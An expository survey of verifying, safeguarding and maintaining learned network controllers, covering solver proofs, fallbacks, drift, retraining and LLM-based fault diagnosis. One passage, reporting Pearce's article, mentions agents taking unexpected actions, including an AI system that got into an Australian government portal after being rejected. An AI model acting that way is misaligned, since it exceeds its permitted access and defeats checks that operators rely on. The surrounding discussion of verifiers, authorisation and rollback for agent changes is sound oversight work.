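As far as they knew, Kazak, Barrett and colleagues were the first to verify controllers trained with deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with a neural network), in *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* (2019). They give a solver the network, a range of inputs and a description of a forbidden output. If the solver finds an input in the range that produces the forbidden output, it returns that input as a counterexample. If it rules out every input, the network never produces the forbidden output within that range, even if the range contains infinitely many values.

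Take a toy congestion controller with a single input, r, the current delay divided by the lowest delay seen so far. A value of 1 means that the path is free of queues. The controller computes:

- h = max(0, 3 − 2r);
- output = h − 0.5, and it raises its sending rate if the output is positive.

The engineer wants the rate to rise whenever r is between 1 and 1.01. The solver therefore looks for a counterexample, which is an r in that range with an output of zero or less. The max function creates two cases. If 3 − 2r is negative, the output is −0.5, but this requires an r above 1.5, outside the range. Otherwise the output is 2.5 − 2r, which is at least 0.48 within the range. Neither case contains a counterexample, so the rule holds. If the engineer extended the range to 1.3, the solver would find a counterexample such as r = 1.3, where the output is −0.1.

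A real neural network has many such max functions, and each can double the number of cases. With 64 of them there are up to 2⁶⁴ cases, or about 18 billion billion. Solvers can rule out most of these in large groups, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) points out that learned network controllers are comparatively easy to verify because experts choose a few meaningful measurements as inputs, so a small neural network is usually enough.

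A controller's action also changes what it observes next. To check several decisions in a row, researchers chain copies of the neural network together and add constraints that link each output to the next input. Checking five decisions by a network with 64 max functions therefore involves 320 max functions. Some rules forbid any bad decision. Others require a good decision eventually, and a controller breaks them if it can loop forever without making one.

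### Results from 2019 and 2021

Eliyahu and colleagues checked six such rules for Pensieve and for Aurora, a congestion controller. In the table, "excellent conditions" means no packet loss and a delay within 1% of the lowest seen, and "heavy loss" means at least half the packets are lost.

| Controller | Rule | Result | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Do not keep the same rate forever in excellent conditions | No violation up to 10 decisions | Seconds |
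| Aurora | Eventually raise the rate in excellent conditions | Violated | Seconds |
| Aurora | Lower the rate at once under heavy loss | Violated | Seconds |
| Aurora | Eventually lower the rate under heavy loss | No violation up to 8 decisions | Seconds to hours |
| Pensieve | Do not show a whole short video at the lowest quality on a fast connection | Violated | Seconds to about an hour |
| Pensieve | Do not keep choosing higher qualities on a slow connection | No violation up to 8 decisions | Seconds to about an hour |

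The second row shows the most serious failure. With no loss and almost no delay, Aurora could keep lowering its rate until it reached the minimum, and then stay there.

The first two rules sound alike, but Aurora broke only one. Kazak and colleagues had earlier asked whether Custard, a congestion controller from the same designers, could settle permanently at a constant rate below the link's capacity. The solver established in about a minute that Custard could not. That result rules out only a constant low rate. As Aurora's failure shows, a controller can also waste a link by slowing down step by step, and an engineer who had not thought of that would not have checked for it.

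The fourth row shows how quickly solving time grows with the number of decisions. The solver needed seconds for up to three decisions, minutes for four to six, and hours for seven or eight. For nine, it had found no answer after 24 hours. If a controller decides once per round trip and a round trip takes 50 milliseconds, nine decisions cover less than half a second of operation. Proofs by induction can sometimes remove the limit on the number of decisions.

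Kazak and colleagues also found faults in Pensieve. One rule required the highest quality for the last piece of a video when the buffer was quite full and recent high-quality pieces had arrived quickly. Pensieve broke this rule, and in 55 of the counterexamples it chose the lowest quality. Download speed multiplied by download time must equal the size of the piece, but the solver could not handle a product of two unknowns. The researchers therefore had to fix the download times and run 160 separate queries, so checking the rule took about 100 minutes.

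DeepRM, which schedules computing jobs in a cloud, had similar problems. It broke three of four rules, partly because its inputs included values used only to display the system's state. Changing these values alone could cause a bad decision.

Both teams warned that the failures do not necessarily show flaws in the original systems. Their solver could not handle the smooth functions inside Custard and Aurora, so they replaced these with max functions and retrained the networks. They also did not model the hand-written checks that some real systems use to override bad decisions.

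### Rules that cover ordinary conditions

These early rules cover only a few extreme situations, so a controller could obey all of them and still misbehave in ordinary traffic. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) instead compares two copies of the same controller that receive slightly different inputs. For example, if the measured download speed rises and nothing else changes, Pensieve should not lower the video quality by three or more levels. This rule does not require an expert to specify the right quality. Six pairs of choices would break it, and the solver checks whether any of them can occur.

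| Controller | Task | Inputs | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | Choosing video quality | 25 | 27,142 or 103,174 adjustable numbers |
| CMARS | Dividing radio capacity between groups of users | 19 | Two or three layers of 32 units |
| Aurora | Congestion control | 9 | Layers of 128 units |

Zangooei and colleagues gave each solver ten minutes per query. For Pensieve, they obtained an answer to most queries when they restricted each input to the middle 60% or 80% of its range, but many more timed out over the full range. The smaller of two versions of Pensieve achieved almost the same reward in training as the larger one and left about 45% fewer queries unanswered. A designer can therefore get more proofs by choosing a smaller network.

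In one counterexample, CMARS assigned 3 of 30 units of radio capacity to a group of users in a lightly loaded network. When the inputs changed by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, it assigned 29. Measurement noise could easily cause a change that small, and an ordinary test would be unlikely to include that exact situation.

Aurora satisfied all three of its rules when each input was limited to the middle 70% of its range, but broke all three over the full ranges. With nine inputs, that limit leaves only 0.7⁹, or about 4%, of the possible combinations. This restriction probably also excludes connections with no loss and minimal delay, where the earlier version of Aurora had failed.

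A proof also applies only to the exact neural network that was verified. Pensieve satisfied some rules at one stage of training but not after further training. An operator who retrained a controller every day, as the Puffer team did with Fugu, would have to verify it again each time. A controller can also satisfy the rules and still perform badly. Zangooei and colleagues note that a controller would pass if it always gave the same output.

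### Building a rule into training

When a solver finds a violation, the engineer has no obvious way to repair the controller. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) therefore puts the verifier inside the training process. The system, later renamed Canopy, builds on Orca, a learned controller that corrects the decisions of the hand-written congestion-control method Cubic.

At each training step, the verifier takes a range of inputs and computes a range that is certain to contain every possible output. In the toy example, inputs from 1 to 1.3 give outputs from −0.1 to 0.5. The rule requires outputs above zero, so the range extends 0.1 too far. The training process reduces the reward by a penalty based on this distance. A yes-or-no result would be much less useful, because most small improvements would leave it at "no".

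Orca left much of a link unused when Yang and colleagues added random errors of up to 5% to its delay measurements. Their new controller, Canopy, was trained with a performance rule, and its 95th-percentile queueing delay was up to 78% lower than Orca's, with similar use of the link. The proofs cover large parts of the input range, but not all of it. In a short survey of learned congestion controllers, *CCLab* (2026) mentions formal verification during training only for Canopy.

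### Searching for avoidable failures

None of these proofs covers the whole system. To prove how much traffic a congestion controller will carry, an engineer would have to model the neural network, the operating system's timing, every queue on the path and the changing capacity of the link over hundreds of round trips. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, consider this impractical. Their tool, REGUARD, runs the controller in a simulator or emulator and searches for the conditions in which it does worst compared with what was possible:

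- regret = score of the best reference method − score of the learned controller, under the same conditions.

Regret is small on a link that has almost failed, because every method scores badly there, so a high regret means that the controller made avoidable mistakes. For Sage, another learned congestion controller, regret is measured against the best of three hand-written methods. On a fast link with occasional packet loss, Sage carried 94% less traffic than one of them, BBR. In the scenarios that REGUARD found, Sage's average performance gap was 63.8%, compared with 1.7% in normal conditions.

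This search shows that the controller can perform at least this badly, but it doesn't rule out worse performance, so an operator still has to allow for that possibility.

REGUARD also turns the failures into simple rules. It compares the controller's decisions with those of the method that succeeded and looks for measurements that often accompany the mistakes, such as unusually high loss. When these measurements recur, a rule makes the controller slightly more or less aggressive. Otherwise the controller runs unchanged. The first set of rules removed 79% to 85% of the gap for Sage, Pensieve and the load balancer Park, without harming normal performance. For Sage that would still leave a gap of about 13%, though further rounds reduced it. Retraining Sage on the difficult scenarios worked less well because it lowered performance in normal conditions.

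### When to hand over to a fallback

A fallback is a simpler trusted method that takes over when the learned controller seems unreliable. The hard part is deciding when that is. Rotman and colleagues, who proposed the buffer-based rule as a fallback for Pensieve, compared three signals. The simplest detects unfamiliar inputs:

1. Before each decision, the software computes the mean and spread of the last ten download speeds.
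2. It passes the five most recent pairs of these numbers to a model that has drawn a boundary around the training data. The synthetic traces needed 30 pairs.
3. If the result falls outside the boundary three times in a row, the buffer-based rule takes over.

Waiting for three results prevents one odd measurement from triggering a handover. But each decision covers about four seconds of video, so playback may stall before the fallback takes over.

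The second signal is disagreement within an ensemble. Rotman and colleagues trained five copies of Pensieve that differed only in their random starting values. At each decision, the software discards the two most unusual answers and measures how much the other three differ. The third signal is disagreement among five networks that predict the future reward of a single copy of Pensieve.

To compare the signals fairly, the researchers adjusted the thresholds so that all three versions performed equally well on familiar traces. Their performance there was better than the buffer-based rule's on all six sets of traces, but worse than that of Pensieve without a safeguard. Some false alarms are unavoidable, so the fallback reduces the gain even when nothing is wrong.

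On the 30 unfamiliar combinations of training and test traces, every version had a better average and a better worst case than plain Pensieve. The version that detected unfamiliar inputs did best on both measures. The version that measured disagreement between reward predictions had the highest peak performance, because it let Pensieve continue in some unfamiliar conditions that it could handle. The version that measured disagreement between copies of Pensieve had a lower average than choosing the quality at random. Rotman and colleagues suspect that the copies had learned different but equally good strategies, and so disagreed even on familiar traces.

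The best safeguard was also the fastest to train. Its model took less than eight seconds, while each extra copy of Pensieve took about eight hours.

A short calculation shows how a cautious fallback can erase the gain. Let g be the learned controller's advantage over the fallback in familiar conditions and L its disadvantage in unfamiliar ones. Let u be the share of time that conditions are unfamiliar, a the share of familiar time lost to false alarms, and m the share of unfamiliar time that the detector misses. Then:

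- average gain over the fallback = (1 − u) × (1 − a) × g − u × m × L.

Suppose g is 5%, L is 50% and u is 2%. Without a safeguard (a = 0 and m = 1), the average gain is 3.9%. A detector with 10% false alarms and 20% misses raises it to about 4.2%. A more cautious setting, with 30% false alarms and only 5% misses, lowers it to about 3.4%, which is worse than no safeguard. An operator might still choose the cautious setting because it nearly eliminates the bad periods, and the average gain is a poor measure of outages. But if the remaining gain is small, running the fallback all the time is simpler.

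### Limits on actions, staged rollout and rollback

Engineers can also let the learned controller run all the time but limit its actions. Orca can only multiply the amount of data Cubic would allow in transit by a factor between one quarter and four. *SafeSABR* (2026) describes a video controller for Starlink satellite connections, whose speed can drop abruptly. Before each download, a separate check predicts whether the quality the controller chose would drain the buffer too far. If so, the check substitutes the highest safe quality, or the lowest available if none is safe.

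The software also records how often the check overrules the controller, which shows whether the controller has mostly learned to stay within the limit or is mostly kept there by the check. In both cases, the protection depends on an accurate prediction of the connection's speed.

Engineers can also limit a controller's reach. In a staged rollout, they start it on a small part of the network and extend it if nothing goes wrong. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, 2026) describes an earlier scheme in which an untrusted program starts in an isolated environment. As it proves trustworthy, it is allowed to act on the live network for a limited time, in a limited area or on a limited set of functions. A small first stage limits the damage, but like a small A/B test, it can miss effects that appear only at full scale.

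Rollback restores the previous configuration after a bad change, so it reduces downtime even if the controller makes as many mistakes as before. This works only if something independent of the controller detects the mistake, and if the old configuration still suits the network.

### Several controllers on one network

The Simplex architecture, developed for safety-critical systems, combines some of these safeguards. A sophisticated controller normally runs the system, and a simpler one takes over when a monitor detects unsafe behaviour. In their September 2026 review, *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, Belter and Głąbowski argue that this design does not transfer directly to telecom networks, where many controllers act on shared equipment, some deciding within milliseconds and others over hours.

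One controller may switch off radio equipment at night to save energy while another moves traffic towards the same equipment to reduce delay. Each decision may pass its own checks, but together they can overload the equipment that remains on. O-RAN is a design for mobile networks that lets operators install control programs from different suppliers. Most methods for handling such conflicts in O-RAN follow fixed rules. Some block one of the actions, and others undo a change after performance has fallen.

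Belter and Głąbowski found no general method for assuring that different controllers remain safe together. An approval can also go out of date between the check and the action. To address this, they propose attaching a list of assumptions to every decision, such as the capacity available and the absence of conflicting changes. If an assumption stops being true, software would check the decision again. The proposal is an early design that leaves open how to record the assumptions, check them fast enough and test the whole system.

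### Checking changes that AI agents propose

Language models are far too large for the solvers that can handle Pensieve, but an operator may not need to verify the model. When an agent writes a configuration change, other software can check the change before anyone applies it. In *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) recommend that the language model interpret the request, gather evidence and draft the change, while conventional controllers, verifiers, authorisation rules and rollback procedures govern its execution.

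Suppose an agent proposes moving traffic off a failing link between two cities. A network verifier works out where packets could go under the proposed configuration, so it can confirm that every office remains reachable and that guest devices still cannot reach the payroll server. A digital twin, a software copy of the network that engineers update with live measurements, can then estimate whether the other links would be overloaded. If the change passes, an authorised person or program approves it, and software applies it and monitors the network for problems.

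This approach works well for configuration changes, because they are explicit and, unlike congestion-control decisions, can usually wait for a check. But the verifier checks only requirements that engineers have written down. If nobody has recorded that the backup office needs a connection, a change that disconnects it will pass. A digital twin's forecast may be wrong if its copy of the network is out of date. Belter and Głąbowski add that even a correct forecast doesn't settle whether the operator should allow the action under current conditions. Authorisation can fail too, as Amazon said it had in the Kiro outage.

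In *Autonomous networks are one thing*, Pearce (2026) reported in November that TM Forum, a telecom industry association, wants to replace trust in agents with proof. The article followed several incidents in which agents took unexpected actions. In one, an AI system got into an Australian government portal after the portal had rejected its first request. Pearce asks how much freedom an operator can safely give an agent without being able to prove what the agent did, why, and whether it stayed within its limits. "Proof" here means evidence about past actions, which can help an operator investigate an incident or decide whether to give an agent more authority. Unlike a solver's proof, it does not rule out a different action later.

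Evidence about a tool also has to reach everyone who depends on it. Sharma and colleagues at the equipment maker Ericsson describe a tool from one supplier that recommends antenna settings to another supplier's agent. When a faulty update makes the recommendations worse, the tool's supplier restricts it internally, but the other supplier's agent continues to follow them. The researchers propose a standard record of how far each tool can be trusted, with automatic notices to other suppliers when a tool's status changes. They prove that a restricted tool can't return to full trust without a period of monitoring. The proof doesn't cover the quality of the tool's recommendations, and they have tested the system only in simulation.

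## What it takes to keep a model running in a network

A proof covers one trained model at one moment, but an operator has to keep a learned tool working for years. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalizing AI/ML in Future Networks*, argue that researchers' neglect of this work is a main reason why so few models reach real networks. Suppose an Internet provider wants to identify the smart devices in its customers' homes, so that it can warn people about insecure ones. Once it has a trained classifier, its staff still have to:

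1. capture traffic without losing packets, and compute the model's features from it;
2. run the model fast enough for its answers to be useful;
3. label some current traffic, to check the model and retrain it;
4. notice when accuracy falls;
5. retrain the model and test the new version before using it;
6. record which data, code and model belong together;
7. make the model run on equipment from several vendors;
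8. decide who responds when it fails at night.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues write that 88% of AI trial projects in the telecom industry never reach live use. The figure is weak evidence because it comes from a Nokia product page for AI services, and some of them work at Nokia. Other teams have measured several of the eight steps directly.

### Eighty nanoseconds per packet

A full 100 Gbit/s link carries 12.5 million 1,000-byte packets a second, or one every 80 nanoseconds. A 3 GHz processor core completes 240 clock cycles in that time, and a single read from main memory can use up most of them. With the smallest Ethernet packets, the interval falls below 7 nanoseconds.

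The equipment must finish a packet every 80 nanoseconds on average, but each packet can take longer because the equipment can process many at once. With 16 cores sharing the work, each core has 1,280 nanoseconds per packet. *Versatile yet Efficient Network Traffic Analysis* (2025) describes Nepco, a pretrained traffic model that runs on a network card with its own processors. The card handled up to 19.8 million packets a second, or one every 50 nanoseconds, although each analysis took more than 2 milliseconds. It could do this because Nepco makes one decision per flow instead of one per packet.

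Most of the tasks that researchers propose for learning have far more time than 80 nanoseconds:

| Task | How often the software acts | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering packets, or counting them for a classifier | Every packet | 80 nanoseconds on average |
| Congestion control | About once per round trip | Milliseconds to tenths of a second |
| Classifying a flow | Once per flow | Until the flow is no longer worth acting on |
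| Choosing video quality | Every few seconds | A fraction of a second |
| Diagnosing a fault | Once per incident | Minutes |
| Forecasting demand for new equipment | Weekly or monthly | Hours or days |

An operator can also sample the traffic. Inspecting one packet in 1,000 reduces 12.5 million packets a second to 12,500, which is enough to measure how much traffic flows between two cities. It works poorly for detecting attacks, because a ten-packet connection has only a 1% chance of appearing in the sample. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) warns that heavy sampling can remove evidence that more elaborate detectors need. Sampling whole connections keeps each one intact, but the detector still gets no data on the others.

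### The cost of collecting features

Before a classifier can run, software has to capture packets, sort them into connections and compute features such as the average packet size. In *CATO*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured this whole process instead of the model alone. Their program searches for a good set of features and a good number of packets to wait for. With 67 possible features and up to 50 packets, there are about 7 × 10²¹ combinations, and the program builds and runs 50 of them, using earlier results to choose what to try next.

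In a test with 28 types of smart device, a standard feature-selection method used the first ten packets of a connection. It reached an F1 of 0.970 and took 7.9 seconds to classify the connection. CATO found features that needed only three packets, and it reached an F1 of 0.979 and took 0.1 seconds. Classifiers that waited for the end of the connection took several minutes. Nearly all of this time was spent waiting for packets to arrive, so a faster processor would have made little difference.

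The computing itself took 1 to 3 microseconds per connection for the most accurate versions CATO found that used no more than the first 100 packets. One reached an F1 of 0.994 with seven packets and 2.04 microseconds of computing. If connections average 100 packets, the link in the example carries 125,000 connections a second, and this classifier would keep about a quarter of one core busy. That estimate excludes the work of receiving and discarding the other 93 packets of each connection.

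Wan and colleagues also tested classifiers of web applications on live traffic at a large university, and measured the highest traffic rate that one core could handle without losing a packet. Accepting an F1 of 0.93 instead of 0.96 raised that rate by 37%, so an operator would need 27% fewer cores. That is a modest saving if each additional mistake takes up an engineer's time. The choice of packets mattered more, since classifiers that waited for the end of a connection handled as little as 27% of the traffic that CATO's classifiers could.

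The F1 scores come from held-out data from the same networks, so they are weak evidence of how well the models generalise. But the timings qualify a warning by Liu, Zhang and colleagues that slow models may be unsuitable for high-speed networks. For small classifiers like these, speed depends much more on what the designer chooses to measure, and when, than on the model.

### Labels for current traffic

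Some tools get their labels without manual labeling, as Fugu did from Puffer's own video deliveries, but for traffic classification someone usually has to identify each flow.

In *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling*, Azizi, Okui and colleagues (2026) measured how many labels it takes to keep a device classifier accurate. Three of the six researchers work at KDDI Research, part of a Japanese telecom company. The team trained a random forest on three months of traffic from 21 types of smart device in a laboratory, then followed the same devices through 2022 and 2023. The classifier's F1 score started at 0.974, fell from mid-2022 and partly recovered in late 2023. The classifier became worse at recognising 11 types, remained good at six, and lost and regained accuracy on four.

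Retraining every week on all the new traffic almost eliminated the decline, but required about 33,000 labels a week. At one minute per label, that is full-time work for 14 people. The researchers therefore tried labelling less:

| Flows labelled | Labels per week | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% at random | About 3,300 | 0.965 |
| 2.7%, chosen by a drift detector | About 900 | 0.917 |
| 0.1% at random | About 33 | 0.897 |
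| 0.1%, those the classifier was least sure about | About 33 | 0.885 |

The version with 33 labels takes about half an hour of labeling, which an operator could manage. But its F1 is much lower than 0.965, so a provider that used it to warn customers about insecure devices would send more warnings to the wrong homes.

The drift detector flags flows whose features are unusual for the device the classifier predicts. Without updates, it caught 77% of the misclassified flows over the two years, but also flagged 51% of the correctly classified ones. Azizi and colleagues conclude that it is better at showing how many flows to label than which ones. When they used it to vary the weekly number of labels, they needed 17% fewer than with a fixed 0.1%, at almost the same F1. On this network that would save about six labels a week, so the method would be worthwhile only on a much larger one.

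Another tool can also supply the labels. *FastFlow* (2025) describes a classifier that ran for a week on a copy of a university's Internet traffic, with up to about 50,000 flows open at once. Its developers trained it on about a million flows that a commercial classifier had labelled. This takes little work, but the new model also learns the commercial classifier's mistakes, and the operator has to keep that classifier to retrain the model.

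### Drift in a large cellular network

The longest record of drift comes from a mobile carrier. *LEAF* (Liu, Bronzino and colleagues, 2021) uses daily measurements from up to 898 base stations in and around a large American city. The measurements run from January 2018 to March 2022 and cover 224 indicators, such as traffic volume and dropped calls. The team, which includes three Verizon employees, trained models to forecast six of these indicators 180 days ahead, because the carrier needs about that long to plan and install new capacity.

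A model trained in mid-2018 and never updated became much less accurate when the COVID-19 lockdown began in spring 2020. It predicted far more mobile traffic than people used while they stayed at home. Its errors shrank later that year, then grew again from March 2021 to a peak in January 2022. In one range of traffic volumes, the errors in early 2022 were more than ten times as large as on the training data. Other types of models drifted in much the same way, as did models trained on anything from one week to one year of data.

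The usual remedy is to retrain the model on a schedule. The table shows how the average error changed, compared with never retraining, when each new model was trained on the latest 14 days of data.

| Retrained every | Number of retrainings | Traffic volume | Dropped calls | Gaps in voice calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 169 | −40% | +48% | −0.4% |
| 30 days | 39 | −31% | −1% | +3% |
| 90 days | 13 | −17% | +8% | +42% |
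| 180 days | 6 | −12% | −4% | +76% |
| 365 days | 3 | −2% | −6% | +6% |

Frequent retraining clearly improved forecasts of traffic volume, but weekly retraining made forecasts of dropped calls much worse. Dropped calls come in bursts, so two recent weeks may resemble the future less than an older period does.

LEAF, a method developed by Liu, Bronzino and colleagues, retrains a model when its errors change noticeably. It finds the conditions in which the model does badly and gives the new model more examples of them. For dropped calls at a fixed set of base stations, LEAF retrained 9 times and reduced the error by 4%, while a monthly schedule retrained 39 times and raised it by 2%. The results are more mixed than the researchers' claim that LEAF consistently does better than the alternatives. On the growing network, its basic version did worse on four of the six indicators than retraining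 on the latest data whenever errors changed, though its best settings did better on five.

In a case study, Liu, Zhang and colleagues predicted the performance of a service in a small data centre. When conditions changed, accuracy fell from 91% to 48%, and automatic retraining brought it back to 90%. Retraining can therefore work well after one abrupt change, but the carrier's data show that it can also do harm, so an operator needs to compare each new model with the old one before switching.

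Drift also varies greatly between tasks. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) cites a traffic classifier whose accuracy fell by 10% in a week, whereas copies of Fugu up to 11 months old performed as well as new ones. For short-term forecasts, an operator may be able to correct the output without changing the model. *Lightweight PID-Based Drift Mitigation for Cellular Traffic Forecasting* (2026) proposes a simple feedback formula that adjusts each forecast based on recent errors. This can't work for forecasts 180 days ahead, because the operator must wait six months to measure their errors.

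### Versions, vendors and on-call duty

Machine-learning operations, or MLOps, is a set of practices for doing this work routinely. Liu, Zhang and colleagues recommend a form of it in which software monitors the model and starts retraining, engineers store matching versions of the data, code and model, and everyone involved uses the same platform.

According to *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* (2026), the mobile-network standards body 3GPP has already specified how falling accuracy can trigger retraining automatically and how operators keep track of model versions. In the carrier's data, however, automatic triggers did not always help, and at the fixed set of base stations they raised the prediction error for gaps in voice calls by 45%.

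Matching versions matter because a model depends on the exact meaning of its inputs. If a software update makes a router report traffic in kilobytes instead of bytes, an engineer who restores last month's model also has to restore or imitate last month's way of computing the features. In the carrier's data, the definitions of some indicators changed, and part of the data on peak users between July 2019 and January 2020 was missing. Errors in forecasting peak users were especially large in those months.

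A model takes more work to maintain when a network uses equipment from several vendors. Wan and colleagues note that many programmable switches and network cards cannot multiply, run loops or handle fractions in the usual way, so engineers have to simplify a model before it will run on them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues describe Planter, a tool that automatically converts models for three kinds of hardware. An operator that retrains weekly for three platforms still has to test 156 converted models a year.

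Someone also has to respond when a model fails at night. An engineer in a network operations centre can switch a classifier off or reload its previous version, but finding out why a forest of 100 decision trees has started to mistake cameras for loudspeakers takes someone who knows the training data. The operator can pay such a person to be on call, or make sure the network runs acceptably without the model until morning.

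### What language models cost to run

Language models are much too slow to examine every packet. In *Escalate or Close* (2026), hosted AI models that judged whether web requests were attacks typically took 300 to 375 milliseconds per request. The link in the earlier example carries at least 3.75 million packets in that time. A small model on a laptop took 21 milliseconds, and a simple model based on short strings of characters took less than one millisecond. The researchers consider the hosted models better suited to checking a copy of the traffic than to delaying each request while they judge it.

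Language models take longer to generate longer answers. In *Free-Text Evaluation of LLMs for 5G Domain Knowledge and Fault Analysis* (2026), three commercial models took an average of 3.4 to 12.3 seconds to answer questions about 5G networks and their faults. Fault diagnosis can tolerate such delays. *Towards LLM-Based Failure Localization in Production-Scale Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes BiAn, a tool at Alibaba Cloud that uses language models to rank the devices most likely to have caused an incident. BiAn takes about 30 seconds, so its answer is ready by the time an engineer has logged in.

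The running cost is also low. BiAn costs $0.18 per incident, or about $36 for a typical week's 202 incidents, and fine-tuning its smaller models cost about $122. *TSGuard* (2025) reports a similar $0.10 per incident for diagnosing faults in cloud systems that run AI software. For security incidents, *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) reports $0.12 per analysis with a model that found 94% of what it should have, and less than a cent with one that found 89%. Microsoft's costs were higher across about 90,000 real investigations. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports a median of $2.04, and one investigation in 20 cost more than $7.82.

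Analysing a flow at $0.008 costs little compared with an engineer's time, but on a network with 10 million flows a day, analysing every flow would cost $80,000 daily. To keep the total low, a cheaper method has to first select which flows to analyse.

The prices also exclude upkeep, which language models need too. BiAn's developers regularly add lessons from past incidents to its written instructions. On difficult incidents, three rounds of these updates raised its accuracy on unseen cases from 37% to 50%. After that, the instructions became so long that the model began to ignore most of the additions. When the team wanted BiAn to use the network's layout and the order of events, the older logs lacked this information, so the team had to wait for new data to accumulate.

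### Who has reason to do the upkeep

A common explanation for the neglect of this work is that researchers get credit for new methods, while operators get credit for networks that do not fail. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Liu, Zhang and colleagues reviewed seven projects, chosen because each dealt with a practical problem, and only two covered managing a model after deployment. Wan and colleagues observe that most research on traffic analysis reports accuracy on recorded traffic and omits what it takes to run the model.

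When operators have a target of a few minutes of downtime a month, every outage counts against them and a slightly better forecast earns them no credit. An engineer who introduces a machine-learning tool may therefore risk more than they stand to gain.

Researchers do publish work on model upkeep. The studies of smart devices and the American carrier focus almost entirely on it, and BiAn appeared at SIGCOMM, a leading networking conference. Company employees co-wrote all three. Access to an operator's data and problems may therefore matter as much as reviewers' preferences.

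A shortage of people who know both machine learning and networking is plausible, but nobody has measured it well. Liu, Zhang and colleagues write that 55% of telecom companies lack data scientists, citing the same Nokia page as for the 88% figure. The VPN detector that relied on byte 49 is a more convincing illustration, because finding that flaw required someone to extract a decision tree from a neural network and know where an Ethernet header ends. When data scientists and network engineers work in separate teams, each team may assume that the other has checked for such flaws.

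### When a simple rule is the better choice

BiAn's results help estimate whether a gain in accuracy justifies the upkeep. Rules and other automated fixes already resolve about 2,400 of Alibaba's network anomalies a week, and only the remaining 202 become incidents for engineers. For these, the company also has a simple rule that identifies the device with the most alerts as the cause. In a test on 357 past incidents, the rule was right 86.3% of the time and BiAn 95.5%. BiAn's basic version, which ignored the network's layout and the order of events, was right 87.2% of the time. That is only 0.9 percentage points better than the rule, so BiAn would hardly have been worth having without the additional development.

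The yearly gain from replacing a rule with a model is roughly:

- net gain = N × d × v − K

Here N is the number of decisions a year, d the increase in the share of decisions that are right, v the value of each additional right decision, and K the yearly cost of upkeep. With 202 incidents a week and a gain of 9.2 percentage points, BiAn would give about 970 more right answers a year. If its upkeep occupied two engineers and cost $400,000 a year, each additional right answer would have to save about $410 to break even. That seems realistic for a large cloud provider, where an unresolved incident can affect many customers. An operator with five incidents a week would gain only 24 right answers a year, and each would have to save nearly $17,000. That operator is better off blaming the device with the most alerts, even though the model is more accurate.

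The calculation is rough, since the 357 incidents excluded trivial ones and a wrong first guess may waste only a few minutes. It also leaves out any outages the model causes, which would add to K. Still, it suggests why large cloud and video companies adopt learned tools more readily than small operators. They make far more decisions with each model, while much of the upkeep costs the same at any size.

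A vendor could spread the upkeep over many small operators if one model worked on all their networks, but re-tests of published models give reason to doubt that it would. An operator can also use machine learning once to find a good rule, and then run only the rule. Facebook did something similar when it replaced its video controller's neural network with a formula. Engineers still have to check the formula when conditions change, but it runs on any equipment that can multiply and add.

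## What operators say about learned tools in interviews and trials

Practitioners' answers only partly support the belief, common among researchers, that operators reject learned tools mainly because they can't see why a black-box model made a choice. A formula that engineers can read does let them see why a choice was made, and it is also easy to maintain.

### The black-box explanation and Metis

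Meng, Wang and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* that operators "firmly hold a general fear" of using deep learning (neural networks with many layers) for critical tasks. They described three problems. When a neural network performs badly, engineers cannot find the part at fault. The network may also be too large and slow for a phone or a switch. Finally, engineers cannot confidently adjust it by hand. If they have to move a flow to another path, for example, they do not know which path would serve it well.

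As evidence of operators' attitudes, Meng and colleagues cite two workshop papers by other researchers. They report no interviews or survey of their own.

Their program, Metis, converts a neural network into something an engineer can read. For a controller that decides from local measurements, such as Pensieve, it produces a decision tree:

1. Metis runs the neural network and records each situation together with the choice it made. If a tree trained on these records strays into situations that the neural network would have avoided, the neural network takes over, and Metis adds its choices there to the records.
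2. It draws a new sample from the records, favouring situations in which a bad choice would be costly.
3. It trains a tree on this sample and prunes the branches that add little accuracy.
4. Engineers can then run the tree in place of the neural network.

The chance that a situation enters the sample in step 2 is proportional to:

- weight = expected total reward − expected total reward after the worst possible choice.

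Suppose a viewer's buffer is almost empty, the expected reward is 10, and the worst choice would lower it to −5. The weight is the difference, 15. With a comfortable buffer, the two rewards might be 20 and 19, for a weight of 1. The first situation is then 15 times as likely to be sampled, so the tree's training concentrates on the choices that could cause a long stall. Trustee, the later auditing program, also trains trees to imitate a model, but Meng and colleagues wanted their tree to replace the neural network as well as explain it.

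Pruning Pensieve's tree from up to 1,000 endpoints to 200 lowered the reward by less than 0.6%. The tree also helped Meng and colleagues correct a fault. On a steady 3 Mbit/s connection, the best choice is always the 2.85 Mbit/s version of the video, but Pensieve chose it only 0.4% of the time and kept switching between a lower and a higher quality. They added more examples of the neglected qualities to the tree's training data, and the new tree did about 1% better than the original neural network. On a 1.2 Mbit/s connection, downloading the neural network delayed the web page by more than nine seconds, while downloading the tree delayed it by 0.06 seconds.

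Metis explains routing software differently, by ranking its decisions. Each pairing of a path with a link on that path receives a weight between 0 and 1, and Metis reduces the influence of pairings with low weights on the neural network. It then searches for the weights that minimise:

- change in the routing + λ₁ × sum of the weights + λ₂ × indecision.

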